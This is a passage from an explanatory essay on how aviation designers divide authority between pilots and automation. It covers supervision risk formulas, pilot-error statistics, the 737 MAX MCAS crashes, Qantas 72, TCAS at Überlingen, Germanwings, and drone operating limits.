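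These probabilities vary by function, even for the same pilot. In the flare, a pilot has a few seconds to notice an error, so r is low, and a clumsy pull on the stick can cause a hard landing or worse. When the software proposes a diversion airport, the pilot may have ten minutes to check the weather and ask questions. The same pilot's supervision could therefore improve the choice of airport but make the flare more dangerous.

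### When the machine has to wait for approval

Putting the human in the loop adds another risk, because approval may come too late or not at all. Let *a* be the chance of this on a flight where the machine's proposal was sound, and let *c* be the chance that the aircraft's default action then ends in catastrophe. The risk becomes:

m(1 − r) + (1 − m)(f + ac)

In this version, r is the chance that the person rejects a bad proposal in time, and f covers catastrophes from wrongly rejecting a good one.

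Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the basic landing system needs approval and one approval in a thousand comes late. If the aircraft then climbs away with plenty of fuel, and one such climb in 10,000 ends in catastrophe, the extra risk is 0.0000001, which hardly matters. If it is short of fuel and one climb in a hundred ends in catastrophe, the extra risk is 0.00001. The total risk is then about 0.000013, which is higher than if the basic system landed unsupervised.

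Go-arounds, in which an aircraft abandons its approach and climbs away, rarely go smoothly. A working group of US regulators, manufacturers, airlines, pilots and researchers (PARC/CAST, 2013) examined records from trained observers who rode in cockpits on normal flights. Some approaches were unstabilised, meaning that the aircraft was too fast, too high or otherwise outside the limits for a good approach. Crews landed safely and within all limits from 87% of these approaches. In another 10% they landed safely but exceeded some limit, for example by touching down slightly long. They went around in only 3%, and 98% of those go-arounds exceeded a limit, such as the maximum speed for the flaps. A designer shouldn't set c to zero merely because the default is a standard manoeuvre, although none of these outcomes was a catastrophe and the crews who went around may have had the worst approaches.

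Routine approvals can cause delays and catch almost no errors. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (Faas, Dargasz and colleagues, 2026) doesn't count them as oversight. In the formula, their r would be close to zero. Approval is therefore most useful when there is time to think and waiting does little harm. Docking often meets both conditions, but the flare meets neither.

### What the formula leaves out

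The calculation above used the same r for both landing systems, but r tends to fall as failures become rarer. Suppose engineers halve the basic system's failure rate, to m = 0.000005, and the supervisor becomes less attentive and catches only 40% of failures. With f unchanged, the supervised risk rises from 0.000003 to 0.000004, even though the system fails half as often.

The values of r and f also affect each other. A pilot who takes over at the slightest doubt catches more real failures but also interrupts more good landings. Training that rewards only quick intervention may therefore raise both.

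r also depends on the kind of failure. If a faulty sensor feeds both the autopilot and the pilot's display, the pilot may see nothing wrong, and r for that failure could be close to zero even if it is 0.8 on average. PARC/CAST warn that a failed sensor can cause a cascade of misleading indications and lead the pilot to respond incorrectly. Crews can sometimes manage such faults, however. In 2005 a Malaysia Airlines Boeing 777 had an in-flight upset near Perth, Australia, after a software anomaly allowed data from an accelerometer already known to be faulty to reach the autopilot and the primary flight computer. The crew's documents had no specific instructions for this, but PARC/CAST count it among the cases in which pilots managed the risk with their own knowledge, skill and experience.

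People can also depend on the machine for their judgment. Faas and colleagues, drawing on Baum and Laux, distinguish between *complementary* arrangements, where the person and the system judge independently, and *hybrid* ones, where the person's picture of the situation comes partly from the system. A pilot who knows the aircraft's position only from the map that the autopilot follows is in a hybrid arrangement. That pilot may notice the aircraft leaving the route on the map, but not an error in the map itself.

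The formula covers only catastrophes. People may still want to approve a diversion so that a human is responsible for it, or because it involves a value judgment. A designer can use the formula to estimate how much requiring that approval would reduce safety.

### What accident rates can show

Airlines don't fly passengers without pilots, so their records can't directly show m. Accident rates reflect pilots and automation working together, so they are closer to the supervised risk.

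Airline accident rates are very low. Holbrook (2019), in *Exploring Human Performance Contributions to Safety in Commercial Aviation*, a NASA presentation, used Boeing's figures of 388 accidents in 244 million jet departures worldwide from 2007 to 2016, or one in about 629,000. For 2018 to 2022, IATA, the airlines' trade association, reported one accident per 810,000 flights, according to *Understanding what goes well to deliver flight safety* by BALPA, the British pilots' union. Boeing and IATA may not count the same events, so the difference is weak evidence of improvement. IATA's *Safety Report 2021* also cautions that a single accident can skew the rate.

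Many of these accidents killed nobody. *Human Performance Contributions to Safety in Commercial Aviation* (Holbrook, Stewart and colleagues, 2019) cites a UK review that put the chance of being in a fatal accident on a commercial passenger jet at two in ten million flights.

That figure puts an upper limit on f. If a catastrophe means a fatal accident, the total already includes every catastrophe that a pilot causes by intervening wrongly. The average f for those flights therefore couldn't have exceeded two in ten million, so the invented value of one in a million is at least five times too high for airliners. With f at this limit and r still at 0.8, the break-even point is one catastrophe in four million flights. A machine that would have catastrophes more often than that on its own would be safer with such a supervisor. A more reliable machine might also be safer with one, because the true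 f could be far below the limit. However, the limit comes from two-pilot airliners, and f and r could be very different for one distracted operator who supervises several drones.

### "Most accidents are pilot error"

The FAA stated in a summary of its research for 2013 that pilot error was a primary factor in 66% to 75% of all accidents. Other estimates go up to 80%. Some people conclude that removing pilots would make flying safer. Holbrook and colleagues quote a 2016 paper in which the ride-hailing company Uber identified pilot error as a leading cause of deaths and argued that air taxi operators would want to reach full autonomy as quickly as possible for safety.

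The basic landing system shows why this doesn't follow. Under supervision it has 30 catastrophes in ten million flights. The supervisor ruins a good landing in ten of them and fails to correct a bad one in the other 20. An investigator could reasonably list pilot error as a factor in all 30, but Pritchett has pointed out that pilots are involved in every accident because they are there. Without the supervisor there would be 100 catastrophes, none of them due to pilot error.

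Deciding whether to remove pilots requires knowing how many accidents would happen without them. The share of accidents involving pilot error doesn't measure this, because it leaves out every flight that a pilot saved. It also combines pilots who caused the trouble with pilots who failed to fix it. Over 60% of the accident reports that PARC/CAST reviewed identified a manual handling error. Some of these pilots made inappropriate control inputs, but others failed to take control properly after the autopilot or automatic throttle had disconnected. In the latter cases, removing the pilot would have left nobody to fly the aircraft when the automation stopped.

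Other errors in the reports involved both the pilots and the automation. PARC/CAST found mistakes in selecting autopilot modes in 27% of accidents, and pilots who were overconfident in the automation in roughly a quarter. In more than half, the pilots had lost track of the flight and weren't ready to take control. One accident can appear in several of these categories, so the percentages can't be added together. The findings suggest that changing the automation, or how it informs the crew, could prevent some of the accidents attributed to pilots.

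### Counting the flights that pilots save

Pilots also deal with many problems that never become accidents. PARC/CAST found that aircraft malfunctions posed a threat on 20% of normal flights, and bad weather on almost 60%. Only one flight in ten went exactly as the crew had first programmed it in the flight management computer. Malfunctions were a factor in only 15% of accidents but appeared in over half of the major incidents, which the crews survived by managing the fault. Aerospace America attributes to Pritchett the claim that just over half of accidents involve a technical failure that the pilots can't resolve, but PARC/CAST's data support "over half" only for major incidents.

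Holbrook combined the 20% figure with accident statistics in what the presentation calls a thought experiment:

1. Of 244 million departures, 388 ended in accidents.
2. If human error contributed to 80% of those accidents, that makes 310.
3. The other 243,999,612 flights had no accident.
4. If pilots intervened to manage a malfunction on 20% of them, that makes about 48.8 million interventions.
5. Dividing 48.8 million by 310 gives about 157,000 interventions for each accident involving human error.

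The ratio has since become an argument for keeping pilots. NASA researchers presented it in *The Important Data You Don't See* (2024), published in the magazine of ALPA, a North American pilots' union that campaigns for at least two pilots on every airline flight. ALPA's British counterpart, BALPA, also used it and pointed out that the true number of interventions is probably much higher, because the ratio covers only malfunctions and not weather, traffic or other people's mistakes.

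*The Unintended Consequences of Focusing on Human Error* (Holbrook and Null, 2023) traces the 80% figure to sources from 2000 and 2003. The original presentation gives a range of 70% to 80% for civil and military aviation together. Using 70% instead of 80% would raise the ratio only to about 180,000.

What counts as an intervention matters far more. PARC/CAST recorded malfunctions as a *threat*, which they define as something that can complicate a flight and potentially reduce its safety margins. Holbrook and colleagues describe the same flights as having malfunctions "requiring flight crew intervention", and the article in ALPA's magazine says pilots intervened to keep the flights safe. A failed cabin light and an engine fire are both malfunctions, but only one of them is likely to bring down an aircraft. The result therefore depends on how many of the 48.8 million would have ended in accidents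 without the pilots:

| Share that would have become accidents | Accidents prevented | Accidents involving human error |
|---|---|---|
| One in 10,000 | 4,880 | 310 |
| One in 157,000 | 310 | 310 |
| One in a million | 49 | 310 |

These shares are not derived from data, but the middle row shows how to interpret the famous ratio. The pilots prevented more accidents than their errors contributed to if more than one malfunction in 157,000 would have become an accident without them. That threshold is low, and crews on today's airliners probably exceed it easily.

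They may clear it partly because designers expect a crew to be there. PARC/CAST found that the aviation system is designed to rely on pilots to reduce risk. Engineers have less reason to write software for a fault if they can leave it to a checklist. An airliner whose pilots suddenly vanished would have a very high m, but an aircraft designed from the start to fly without a crew might handle many of the same faults automatically. Counts of pilot saves therefore measure the value of pilots in today's airliners, not in aircraft that might replace them.

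Pilots can make a huge number of saves and still make flights more dangerous overall. Suppose the supervisor of the refined landing system also deals with a minor fault on 20% of flights. Over ten million flights, the supervisor would intervene two million times and there would be about ten catastrophes. That is some 200,000 interventions per catastrophe, a higher ratio than NASA's. Yet removing the supervisor would reduce the catastrophes from about ten to one, because almost none of the faults would have caused any harm.

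Holbrook and Null's conclusion is more cautious than the unions'. They argue that removing or restricting pilots without first understanding what they contribute introduces unknown risks, and that designs meant to protect an aircraft from human error can also leave people unable to rescue it.

Holbrook and colleagues interviewed 21 airline pilots between flights at a US airport to find out what pilots contribute, and asked each to describe an unexpected event from routine work. The pilots described anticipating when a procedure wouldn't work, listening to other crews on the radio and planning a go-around in case the aircraft ahead was slow to leave the runway. The researchers then searched recorded flight data for similar behaviour. They used an algorithm to identify which conditions tended to precede excessive speed at 1,000 feet. On some flights with those conditions, the aircraft was not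 going too fast at that height, and the records showed that the pilot had reset the target speed or slowed the descent in time.

These methods can identify useful behaviour, but they can't estimate r. The interviewers didn't ask how often the events happened, and the flight data don't show why the pilots acted or what would have happened if they hadn't. Holbrook and colleagues also warn against treating an action as good because the flight ended well. A rejected take-off, for instance, is only sometimes safer than continuing.

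### Estimating the numbers for a new design

Trials can measure some of what operational records leave out. The US research organisation MITRE timed flight crews completing recovery procedures, with steps such as lowering the nose, adding power and levelling the wings. It compared those times with the time available to avert an accident, and checked whether the crews performed the steps in the right order. From this it calculated a probability of error for each scenario. Subtracting that probability from one gives a rough estimate of r for a particular failure, although crews who know they are in a trial may be more alert than crews on an ordinary night flight.

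To estimate f, researchers also have to include flights on which the machine works correctly and see how often people interfere, which they can't do if every session has a failure. A practical trial couldn't measure a rate of one in a million, but it could show whether a new display or a false alarm makes wrong interventions more common.

Another option is to move a single function from the person to the machine and compare the results. *Towards safe collaboration between autonomous pilots and human crews* (Agbeyibor, Ruia and colleagues, 2024) describes a flight simulator experiment that did this. A person who wasn't a pilot worked with an automated pilot on a maritime surveillance mission in which flying over enemy ships damaged the aircraft. In one version, the automated pilot followed its waypoints, and the person had to intervene to keep it away from the ships. In the other, the automated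 pilot avoided the ships itself, using control barrier functions, which are mathematical limits that keep a vehicle out of forbidden areas. When the automated pilot handled avoidance, the aircraft suffered less damage and the team's performance was more predictable, but missions took longer. The result supports automating avoidance for that crew. It doesn't show that trained pilots would have been equally poor at avoiding the ships, or that the person should have lost control of the rest of the mission.

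Even without good estimates, a designer can ask what information the person would have at the moment of decision that the machine would lack. In the fog-landing arrangement, the pilot approves the landing at 200 feet. If the pilot can usually see the runway by then, they may notice a truck that the aircraft's sensors can't detect, and their approval could be worth the risk of a late answer. If the fog is so thick that the pilot sees nothing until touchdown, they can only check the same kind of information the machine already has. It would then make more sense to let the landing continue by default, keep the pilot on the loop with the power to order a climb, and give them an independent instrument that could reveal a reason to climb.

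## Deciding who prevails when pilot and machine disagree

A pilot who supervises a machine can reject what it does. Designers can also give the machine the power to reject what the pilot does. Suppose a pilot rolls an airliner into a steep turn to avoid another aircraft, and the software calculates that the bank is becoming dangerous. The designers could have chosen any of three responses:

- **Advise:** a warning sounds, but the aircraft keeps rolling for as long as the pilot commands it.
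- **Resist:** the controls push back, and the pilot can continue by pushing harder.
- **Forbid:** the aircraft stops rolling at the limit, however far the pilot moves the controls.

The aircraft that blocks the pilot's input is the safest of the three if the pilot has misjudged the turn, but the most dangerous if a sensor has failed and the bank is actually shallow. Designers can't know in advance whether the pilot or the machine will be wrong on a given flight, so they have to consider which error is more likely and whether the other controller could still correct it.

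### The pilot's claim to the last word

The classic argument for letting the pilot prevail, made by Billings (1991) at NASA in *Human-Centered Aircraft Automation*, is that the pilot is responsible for a safe flight and must therefore remain in command. To command a flight, pilots must take an active part in it, have the information they need, and be able to monitor the automation, which therefore has to behave predictably. The automation should monitor the pilots too, because they also make mistakes, and each needs information about the other's intent. Dekker, in *Human-centred automation for ATM*, recalls that Billings applied the same reasoning to air traffic control, arguing that you can't hold controllers responsible for something over which they lack full authority.

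Under the rule from Flemisch and colleagues (2012), responsibility should not exceed authority, and authority should not exceed ability. The second requirement can be a reason not to give authority to a pilot who has no time to understand a warning and act on it.

Flemisch and colleagues also separate the authority to control a vehicle from the authority to change who controls it. In one of their examples, an automated car takes over in an emergency because the driver would react too slowly, but the driver can still take control back. This breaks their rule, because the driver keeps an authority without the ability to use it well. Flemisch and colleagues accepted the inconsistency because the law required that drivers always be able to override the automation.

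Inagaki and Sheridan (2012) argue in *Authority and responsibility in human–machine systems* that whether a human must have final authority depends on the context. The history of flight supports this view, because people have died both when the machine had too much authority and when the pilot did.

### Limits that a pilot can or cannot exceed

Airbus and Boeing handle disagreements between pilot and software differently in their fly-by-wire airliners. On an Airbus in its normal control mode, a pilot who holds the stick fully to one side can bank the aircraft to 67 degrees but no further. The software also limits the load on the aircraft and its *angle of attack*, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. If that angle grows too large, the wing stalls. On a Boeing 777, the control wheel pushes back beyond a bank of about 35 degrees, but a pilot who pushes hard enough can keep rolling.

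Hard limits let pilots react without careful judgment. A pilot who suddenly sees a mountain ahead can pull the stick all the way back and get close to the steepest climb the wings allow, without having to sense how near the aircraft is to a stall.

Soft limits let pilots exceed them in emergencies that the designers didn't foresee. In 1985 a China Airlines Boeing 747 fell out of control over the Pacific, and its crew recovered with a pull of about 5 g, roughly twice what the Airbus software would permit. The aircraft was badly damaged but landed. Hard limits might have prevented that recovery, although they might also have stopped the aircraft from rolling over in the first place.

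Software can enforce a limit only as well as it can measure the aircraft's state. Airbus computers therefore drop some limits when they detect that too many measurements are unreliable, which gives the pilots more authority when their own information is also less reliable. This happened on Air France flight 447 in 2009 after ice blocked its airspeed probes.

### Switching off an autopilot or pushing against it

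The rules for autopilots favour the pilot more clearly. eCFR's *Flight guidance system*, the US rule for large aeroplanes, requires each pilot to have a quick disconnect control on the control wheel or its equivalent. In normal conditions, disconnecting must cause no more than a minor disturbance to the flight path. A light and a sound must then warn both pilots, because one of them has to start flying immediately. The manufacturer must also assess what would happen if the autopilot failed to disconnect.

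The FAA's *AC 25.1329-1C* (2014) gives manufacturers guidance on meeting this rule. Pilots should be able to find the disconnect button by touch and press it without shifting their grip. If the safety assessment shows a need for a second way to disconnect, a circuit breaker isn't acceptable for that purpose.

A pilot may also apply force to the controls against the autopilot without switching it off first, perhaps to climb immediately after a collision warning. The FAA recommends that the autopilot disconnect when the force is large enough to show that the pilot means to overpower it, but not when someone bumps the control column while getting into the seat. On some aircraft, 25 pounds of force is enough except during an approach. Manufacturers may set a higher threshold for approaches, landings and go-arounds to reduce unwanted disconnections.

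The guidance also covers pilots who "help" the autopilot with a smaller, sustained force, a habit that has caused some crashes, according to the FAA's handbook. The automatic trim should not oppose that force in a way that makes the aircraft lurch when the autopilot disconnects.

Other aircraft have had slightly different rules. For large helicopters, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Automatic pilot and flight guidance system* requires that a single pilot can overpower the autopilot and that each pilot can disengage it. For small aeroplanes, the Code's *Automatic pilot system* (2010) accepted either capability alone.

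Disconnecting the autopilot doesn't disable software built into the flight controls, such as the Airbus limits. Different rules cover failures of that software. For systems that make an aircraft more stable, a manufacturer may rely on the pilot to initially counter a failure by switching the system off or moving the controls in the normal way, as long as this takes no exceptional skill or strength. Boeing relied on pilots this way when it certified the 737 MAX.

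### MCAS

The 737 MAX has larger engines than the previous 737, mounted higher and farther forward. According to the FAA (2022), the engines make the control column feel lighter than regulations allow as the aircraft approaches a stall. Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to correct this. At a high angle of attack, MCAS turns the horizontal stabiliser, the large surface at the tail, to push the nose down. It works only when the flaps are up and the autopilot is off, so a pilot flying by hand can't turn MCAS off by disconnecting the autopilot.

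The original MCAS took its angle of attack from a single sensor, although the aircraft had two. In NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), the US accident investigation board describes what happened when that sensor gave a false high reading:

1. The pilots retracted the flaps after take-off, and MCAS turned the stabiliser nose-down for about ten seconds.
2. A pilot pressed the trim switch on the control wheel to raise the nose again. This stopped MCAS, but it also reset it.
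3. Five seconds after the pilot released the switch, the sensor was still giving a high reading, so MCAS pushed the nose down again.
4. The cycle repeated for as long as the false reading and the pilot's corrections continued.

Each command moved the stabiliser by a set amount from its current position, so nose-down trim accumulated if the pilot had undone only part of the previous command. Eventually the pilot could not hold the nose up by pulling on the column, which moves only the elevator, a smaller panel on the back of the stabiliser.

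Three crews encountered this fault on passenger flights. On a Lion Air flight in October 2018, the captain noticed the unwanted trim and used two cutout switches to disconnect the stabiliser's motor. The crew trimmed by hand for the rest of the flight and landed. The *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) by Indonesia's transport safety committee (KNKT) notes that this crew had discussed the aircraft's earlier problems with an engineer before departure, which may have helped them identify the fault.

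The same aircraft took off the next morning with a different crew and crashed, killing all 189 people aboard. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in the last six minutes. The captain countered it each time and kept the aircraft under control, but then handed over to the first officer without explaining how much nose-up trim the aircraft needed. The first officer trimmed too little. According to KNKT, the force on the column reached 103 pounds while the aircraft continued to descend.

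In March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines crew discussed the cutout switches and apparently used them, but the aircraft was already trimmed nose-down. The switches cut off the pilots' electric trim as well as MCAS, so the crew had to keep pulling on the column. The flight data indicate that about 32 seconds before impact, the switches were back in the position that powered the electric trim. The pilots briefly trimmed the nose up, and five seconds later MCAS pushed it down again. The aircraft crashed, killing all 157 people aboard.

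Boeing's safety assessment assumed that pilots would respond to a malfunction within three seconds, but both Lion Air crews took about eight, according to NDTV's *Indonesia's Lion Air Crash Report Recommends Redesign, Better Pilot Training*. Boeing had tested pilots in a simulator by moving the stabiliser as MCAS would, but it didn't simulate the sensor failure that would cause this movement, so the pilots saw none of the failure's other effects. On the real flights, the failed sensor also made the captain's control column shake to warn of a stall and triggered warnings that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. The NTSB found that these combined alerts did not prompt the accident crews to start the right procedure immediately.

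According to the NTSB, Boeing said its simulator tests included MCAS operating to its maximum authority, but AirlineRatings, summarising the Indonesian investigation, reports that Boeing tested neither the full 2.5 degrees of stabiliser movement available at low speed nor repeated activations. Boeing rated an unwanted activation as a "major" hazard, two categories below "catastrophic", which required a less rigorous analysis of the possible causes than a higher rating would have.

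The pilots had the authority to switch MCAS off, but Boeing had given them little ability to recognise when they should. KNKT found no mention of MCAS in the flight crew manuals or training. The warning that the two sensors disagreed did not work on aircraft without an optional display, which Lion Air had not chosen. In Flemisch and colleagues' terms, the certification gave pilots a responsibility that exceeded their ability.

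Regulators grounded the aircraft, and Boeing changed the software in four ways that the FAA describes:

- MCAS compares both sensors and doesn't use a reading that differs from the other by more than 5.5 degrees.
- It activates once for each high-angle event, and the pilot's trim switch no longer resets it.
- It stops before the stabiliser reaches a position that the pilot couldn't counter with the column alone.
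- A monitor compares the two flight control computers and shuts down erroneous stabiliser commands from either.

Boeing also made the sensor warning standard and added training. But the FAA no longer accepted a design in which safe flight after any foreseeable stabiliser failure depended on how promptly pilots carried out an emergency procedure. MCAS can still push against the pilot, though Boeing's *737 Updates* says pilots can override it at any time.

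### Qantas flight 72

Comparing sensors is a good safeguard, but it doesn't always work. In October 2008, a Qantas Airbus A330 was flying from Singapore to Perth, cruising at 37,000 feet. Three units supplied its flight control computers with data such as speed and angle of attack, and one began to send short bursts of false values. *In-flight upset* (ATSB, 2011) reports that two minutes later the computers responded to a false angle of attack by pitching the aircraft down. At least 110 of the 303 passengers were hurt.

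The command lasted less than two seconds, but it threw almost everyone not wearing a seat belt against the ceiling, according to FlightGlobal. A second, milder pitch-down followed nearly three minutes later. The autopilot had disconnected before the first one, so the disconnect button offered no protection.

The ATSB, Australia's transport safety bureau, established that the other two units worked correctly throughout. The faulty unit did not mark its data as invalid, and the computers' filter couldn't handle repeated spikes 1.2 seconds apart. Aviation Safety Network's *Accident Airbus A330-303 VH-QPA, Tuesday 7 October 2008* lists among the ATSB's findings that Airbus's safety assessment in the early 1990s had not fully considered frequent spikes from one unit. Three sensors therefore don't guarantee a correct result, which also depends on how the software combines their data. A simple majority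 vote fails if two sensors freeze at the same wrong value, because they will outvote the good one.

This was the only known case of that weakness causing a pitch-down in over 28 million flight hours on the A330 and A340, according to the ATSB text in flyingpenguin's *Final ATSB Report on 2008 Qantas flight QF72*. Airbus redesigned the software afterwards. If the limits prevented even two equally serious upsets over the same hours, they prevented more harm than the flaw caused. Still, the people on flight 72 could not opt out of that tradeoff, and the pilots had no time to prevent the first pitch-down.

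### When the machine should prevail

The test for human supervision also works with the roles reversed. Let *p* be the chance per flight that the pilot alone would cause a catastrophe, *s* the chance that the machine prevents it, and *w* the chance that the machine ruins a flight that the pilot would have completed safely. Giving the machine authority makes the flight safer only if:

p × s > (1 − p) × w

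Suppose the machine prevents nine in ten of the crashes pilots would otherwise have. If pilots alone would crash once in 100,000 flights, the machine reduces total crashes only if it causes fewer than about one crash in every 111,000 flights that would have been safe. If pilots alone would crash once in ten million flights, the limit is about one in 11 million. The same equipment could therefore make a fighter safer but an airliner more dangerous, because fighters crash more often.

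Fighter pilots sometimes fly low and fast on purpose, and hard turns can drain enough blood from the brain to make them faint. The US F-16 has an automatic ground-collision avoidance system for these situations. Its computer repeatedly calculates the path the aircraft would follow if it rolled upright and pulled up at 5 g, and compares this path with a stored terrain map. If the path would come too close to the ground, the system flies the manoeuvre and then returns control to the pilot. In 2016 it saved a student pilot over Arizona who had fainted during a hard turn.

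Its designers required the system first to do no harm, second not to interfere with the mission, and third to prevent collisions. They treated a recovery as a nuisance if it began while an alert pilot would still have been comfortable continuing. The system therefore waits until the last second or two in which a pull-up can still work. Waiting keeps *w* small but lowers *s* somewhat, because a slight error in the map or the aircraft's position matters more so close to the ground. The pilot can override the manoeuvre.

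The US Air Force credits the system with saving more than ten pilots since it entered service in 2014. These saves are better evidence than the millions of pilot interventions counted on airliners, because in each case the aircraft was about to hit the ground. But a full assessment would also count harmful activations and pilots the system failed to save.

A machine can also have priority without touching the controls. Airliners carry a collision-avoidance system, TCAS, which coordinates with the TCAS on an approaching aircraft so that one crew is instructed to climb and the other to descend. On 1 July 2002, a Russian airliner and a cargo Boeing 757 were on a collision course over Überlingen, Germany. A Swiss air traffic controller told the Russian crew to descend, and moments later their TCAS instructed them to climb. They followed the controller. The cargo crew followed their TCAS and also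 descended, and the collision killed all 71 people on the two aircraft.

Either instruction to the Russian crew could have worked if the other aircraft had done the opposite. The two TCAS units had coordinated their instructions, but the controller didn't know what those instructions were. International rules now require pilots to follow TCAS when its instructions conflict with a controller's, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. On most airliners a pilot still carries out the manoeuvre, so TCAS can override the controller only through the pilot, who can refuse an instruction to descend into a hill.

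### A slip and a deliberate act

SpaceShipTwo was a rocket plane that folded its tail upwards to slow its return to the atmosphere. Locks held the tail down during the powered climb. The crew was supposed to release them at 1.4 times the speed of sound, once the air would no longer force the tail up. On a test flight in October 2014, the copilot released them at about 0.8. The air forced the tail up, although nobody had commanded it to fold, and the vehicle broke apart. The copilot died, and the pilot survived with serious injuries.

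US investigators concluded that the builder, Scaled Composites, had failed to protect the vehicle against a single human error that could be catastrophic. The company had assumed trained pilots would release the locks at the right time. A mechanism that blocked the release at lower speeds would have prevented the crash. Virgin Galactic, which operated the vehicles, later added one.

The crew needed to unlock the tail during the climb so that, if the locks jammed, they could shut down the rocket before going too high to return safely with the tail down. Even this simple interlock could create the same danger if it stuck closed, so its designers have to make sure the crew can detect that failure while they still have time to abort.

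The copilot of Germanwings flight 9525 deliberately crashed the aircraft on 24 March 2015. He waited until the captain had left the cockpit, locked the door and set the autopilot's target altitude to 100 feet. The Airbus descended into the French Alps, killing all 150 people aboard. The software that kept the aircraft from stalling or banking too steeply did not prevent the crash, because the descent stayed within safe speeds, angles and loads. The door lock, designed to stop hijackers, prevented the captain from returning to the cockpit, and he was the only person who could have intervened.

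An interlock works against slips because a pilot who makes one would usually agree a moment later that the action should have been blocked. A malicious pilot, however, will look for a way around the interlock. Protection against such a pilot requires someone or something with authority that the pilot can't remove, but if that authority failed, it could leave an innocent crew unable to regain control.

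### Four questions for each function

Together these cases suggest four questions that a designer can ask about any function in which the pilot and the machine might disagree.

Who should prevail depends partly on how much time remains. The machine can advise a pilot who has minutes to consider a diversion, but advice may come too late for one who is two seconds from hitting a mountain. Designers should base response times on trials with the full set of alarms rather than assume three seconds.

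A machine should lose authority when its sensors disagree, and the crew should be told. The designer also needs to check for faults that could affect several sensors at once, or pass through the filter as the data spikes did on Qantas 72.

Whether the pilot or the machine should prevail depends partly on whether the other can undo the action. An unwanted climb at high altitude usually leaves time to level off. A violent pitch-down can injure people before anyone can respond, and unlocking a movable tail at the wrong speed can destroy the vehicle. The override must also leave the pilot with the means to recover, which the 737's cutout switches did only in part.

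If a single failure or slip can lead to catastrophe, the design needs an independent check before the action takes effect. One bad sensor could trigger the original MCAS, and moving a lever too early led to the SpaceShipTwo accident.

The answers point towards different arrangements:

| Situation | Who should usually prevail |
|---|---|
| There is time to think, and the person may have information the machine lacks | The pilot, with advice from the machine |
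| The sensors disagree | The pilot, after a clear warning that the machine has given up authority |
| There is almost no time, the sensors agree, and the pilot could reverse a false activation | The machine at first, with an override for the pilot |
| One slip would destroy the vehicle, and a reliable measurement shows when the action is safe | An interlock, with a separate and deliberate way to bypass it if it fails |

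Some situations fit none of these rows. If there is no time, the sensor readings are doubtful and neither pilot nor machine could undo a mistake, changing who prevails won't make the flight safe. The designer should keep the vehicle out of such situations.

### An autopilot that the crew cannot disconnect

The Germanwings crash strengthened the case for an autopilot that nobody aboard can switch off, which people had already proposed as a defence against hijackers. Once activated, it would fly to an airport and land whatever anyone in the cockpit did, so passengers wouldn't have to rely on the state of mind of one person behind a locked door. It would also protect against a confused crew disconnecting a working autopilot.

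An autopilot with no disconnect button would not by itself have saved flight 9525, because the copilot used the autopilot to descend. The system would also have had to reject the altitude he selected, which would have required distinguishing his descent from a legitimate one. A crew with smoke in the cabin may also descend quickly, and the computer can't observe a pilot's intentions. Someone on the ground could decide instead, but attackers could try to imitate that person, and a lost radio link could leave nobody in charge.

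Accident rates also count against the locked autopilot. Investigators attributed at least two airliner crashes between 2007 and 2016 (Germanwings and a Mozambican flight in 2013) to a pilot's deliberate act. Boeing counted 244 million jet departures in those years, so the rate was roughly one in 120 million. Even if the locked autopilot prevented every such crash, it would save more flights than it destroyed only if it fatally locked out a capable crew less often than once in 120 million departures. The software weakness behind the Qantas 72 upset caused one known pitch-down in just over 28 million flight hours on A330s and A340s, which fly long routes, so the number of flights was far smaller. Nobody died on that flight, but the crew could still fly the aircraft afterwards. If a locked autopilot had been acting on the same false data, they might have had no way to recover.

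Removing the disconnect button would also conflict with the US rule for large aeroplanes, which requires one for each pilot. By Billings's reasoning, the crew could no longer be held responsible for the flight while the system was locked. That responsibility would pass to whoever designed or activated the system.

A lock that two people must release together would stop one malicious pilot from disconnecting the system alone, but it would also stop a healthy, honest pilot from doing so if the other pilot fainted. Giving the second key to someone on the ground would bring back the problems of the radio link. An emergency landing system that activates when nobody responds is a better way to handle a pilot fainting, because a conscious pilot can still switch it off.

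More limited protection looks easier to justify. An autopilot could reject a target altitude below the surrounding mountains unless the aircraft was on an approach to a runway, while still letting the pilot disconnect it and fly by hand. This would catch a mistyped altitude, and wrongly rejecting a safe one would usually do little harm. It would not stop a pilot determined to crash, who could disconnect the autopilot and push the nose down. A computer with the power to stop that pilot could also overrule a good crew if it was faulty, so only another person, in the cockpit or able to get into it, could oppose the pilot without creating that risk.

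## Setting limits before flight and enforcing them in flight

When nobody can intervene in a flight, people control it only through what they decided beforehand. If a drone carrying blood samples across an estuary loses its radio link halfway, nobody can turn it round, but people have already decided where it may fly, how much wind it may enter and what it should do if the link fails. The crew of an aircraft can also briefly be unable to intervene. The computers on Qantas flight 72 pitched the aircraft down in less than two seconds, so only a safeguard already in the software could have stopped them.

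### Writing limits that a vehicle can follow

A system's operating limits are the conditions for which it has approval. Engineers also call them its *operational design domain*. "Good weather" is too vague for a computer to apply, so each limit needs something that a sensor or a person can measure, a threshold and a response. Here are some for the estuary drone, with invented figures:

| Subject | Limit | Response |
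|---|---|---|
| Area | Within 500 metres of the planned route | Steer back towards the route |
| Altitude | Between 60 and 110 metres above the water | Climb or descend back into this band |
| Weather | Wind below 12 metres per second | Head for the nearest landing site once the wind reaches 10 |
| Traffic | No other aircraft within a kilometre | Move away and hover until it has passed |
| Vehicle health | Enough charge to reach a landing site with 20% to spare | Land at the nearest site |
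| Manoeuvres | No bank over 30 degrees, and no landing except at three listed sites | Refuse the command |

Software can keep the drone inside a mapped boundary, but it can't keep the wind below a set speed. The drone may turn for shore when the wind reaches 10 metres per second and still meet 14, so it also needs instructions for flying outside its limits. The responses to different limits can also conflict. If the battery is low and another aircraft is circling over the nearest landing site, the battery limit requires the drone to land and the traffic limit requires it to wait, so somebody has to decide in advance which limit takes priority.

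In the United States, the manufacturer, the regulator and the operator share this work, as Blanks, Cook and colleagues explain in *Roles and Responsibilities for Operational Control*, a white paper for the standards body ASTM. The manufacturer designs and tests the product, and the regulator approves it, with any limitations that apply. The operator, the company or person in charge of the flights, then decides when, where and how to fly within those limitations. The regulator also approves the operator's written procedures. For example, the manufacturer might show that the drone can handle a wind of 15 metres per second, and the operator might set a limit of 12 because the estuary is gusty.

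Blanks and colleagues warn that an automated system's capabilities may be less clear than a conventional aircraft's, and they want manufacturers to define those capabilities. Otherwise an operator has to set a wind limit for software without knowing how it behaves in wind.

### Checking each command before the vehicle carries it out

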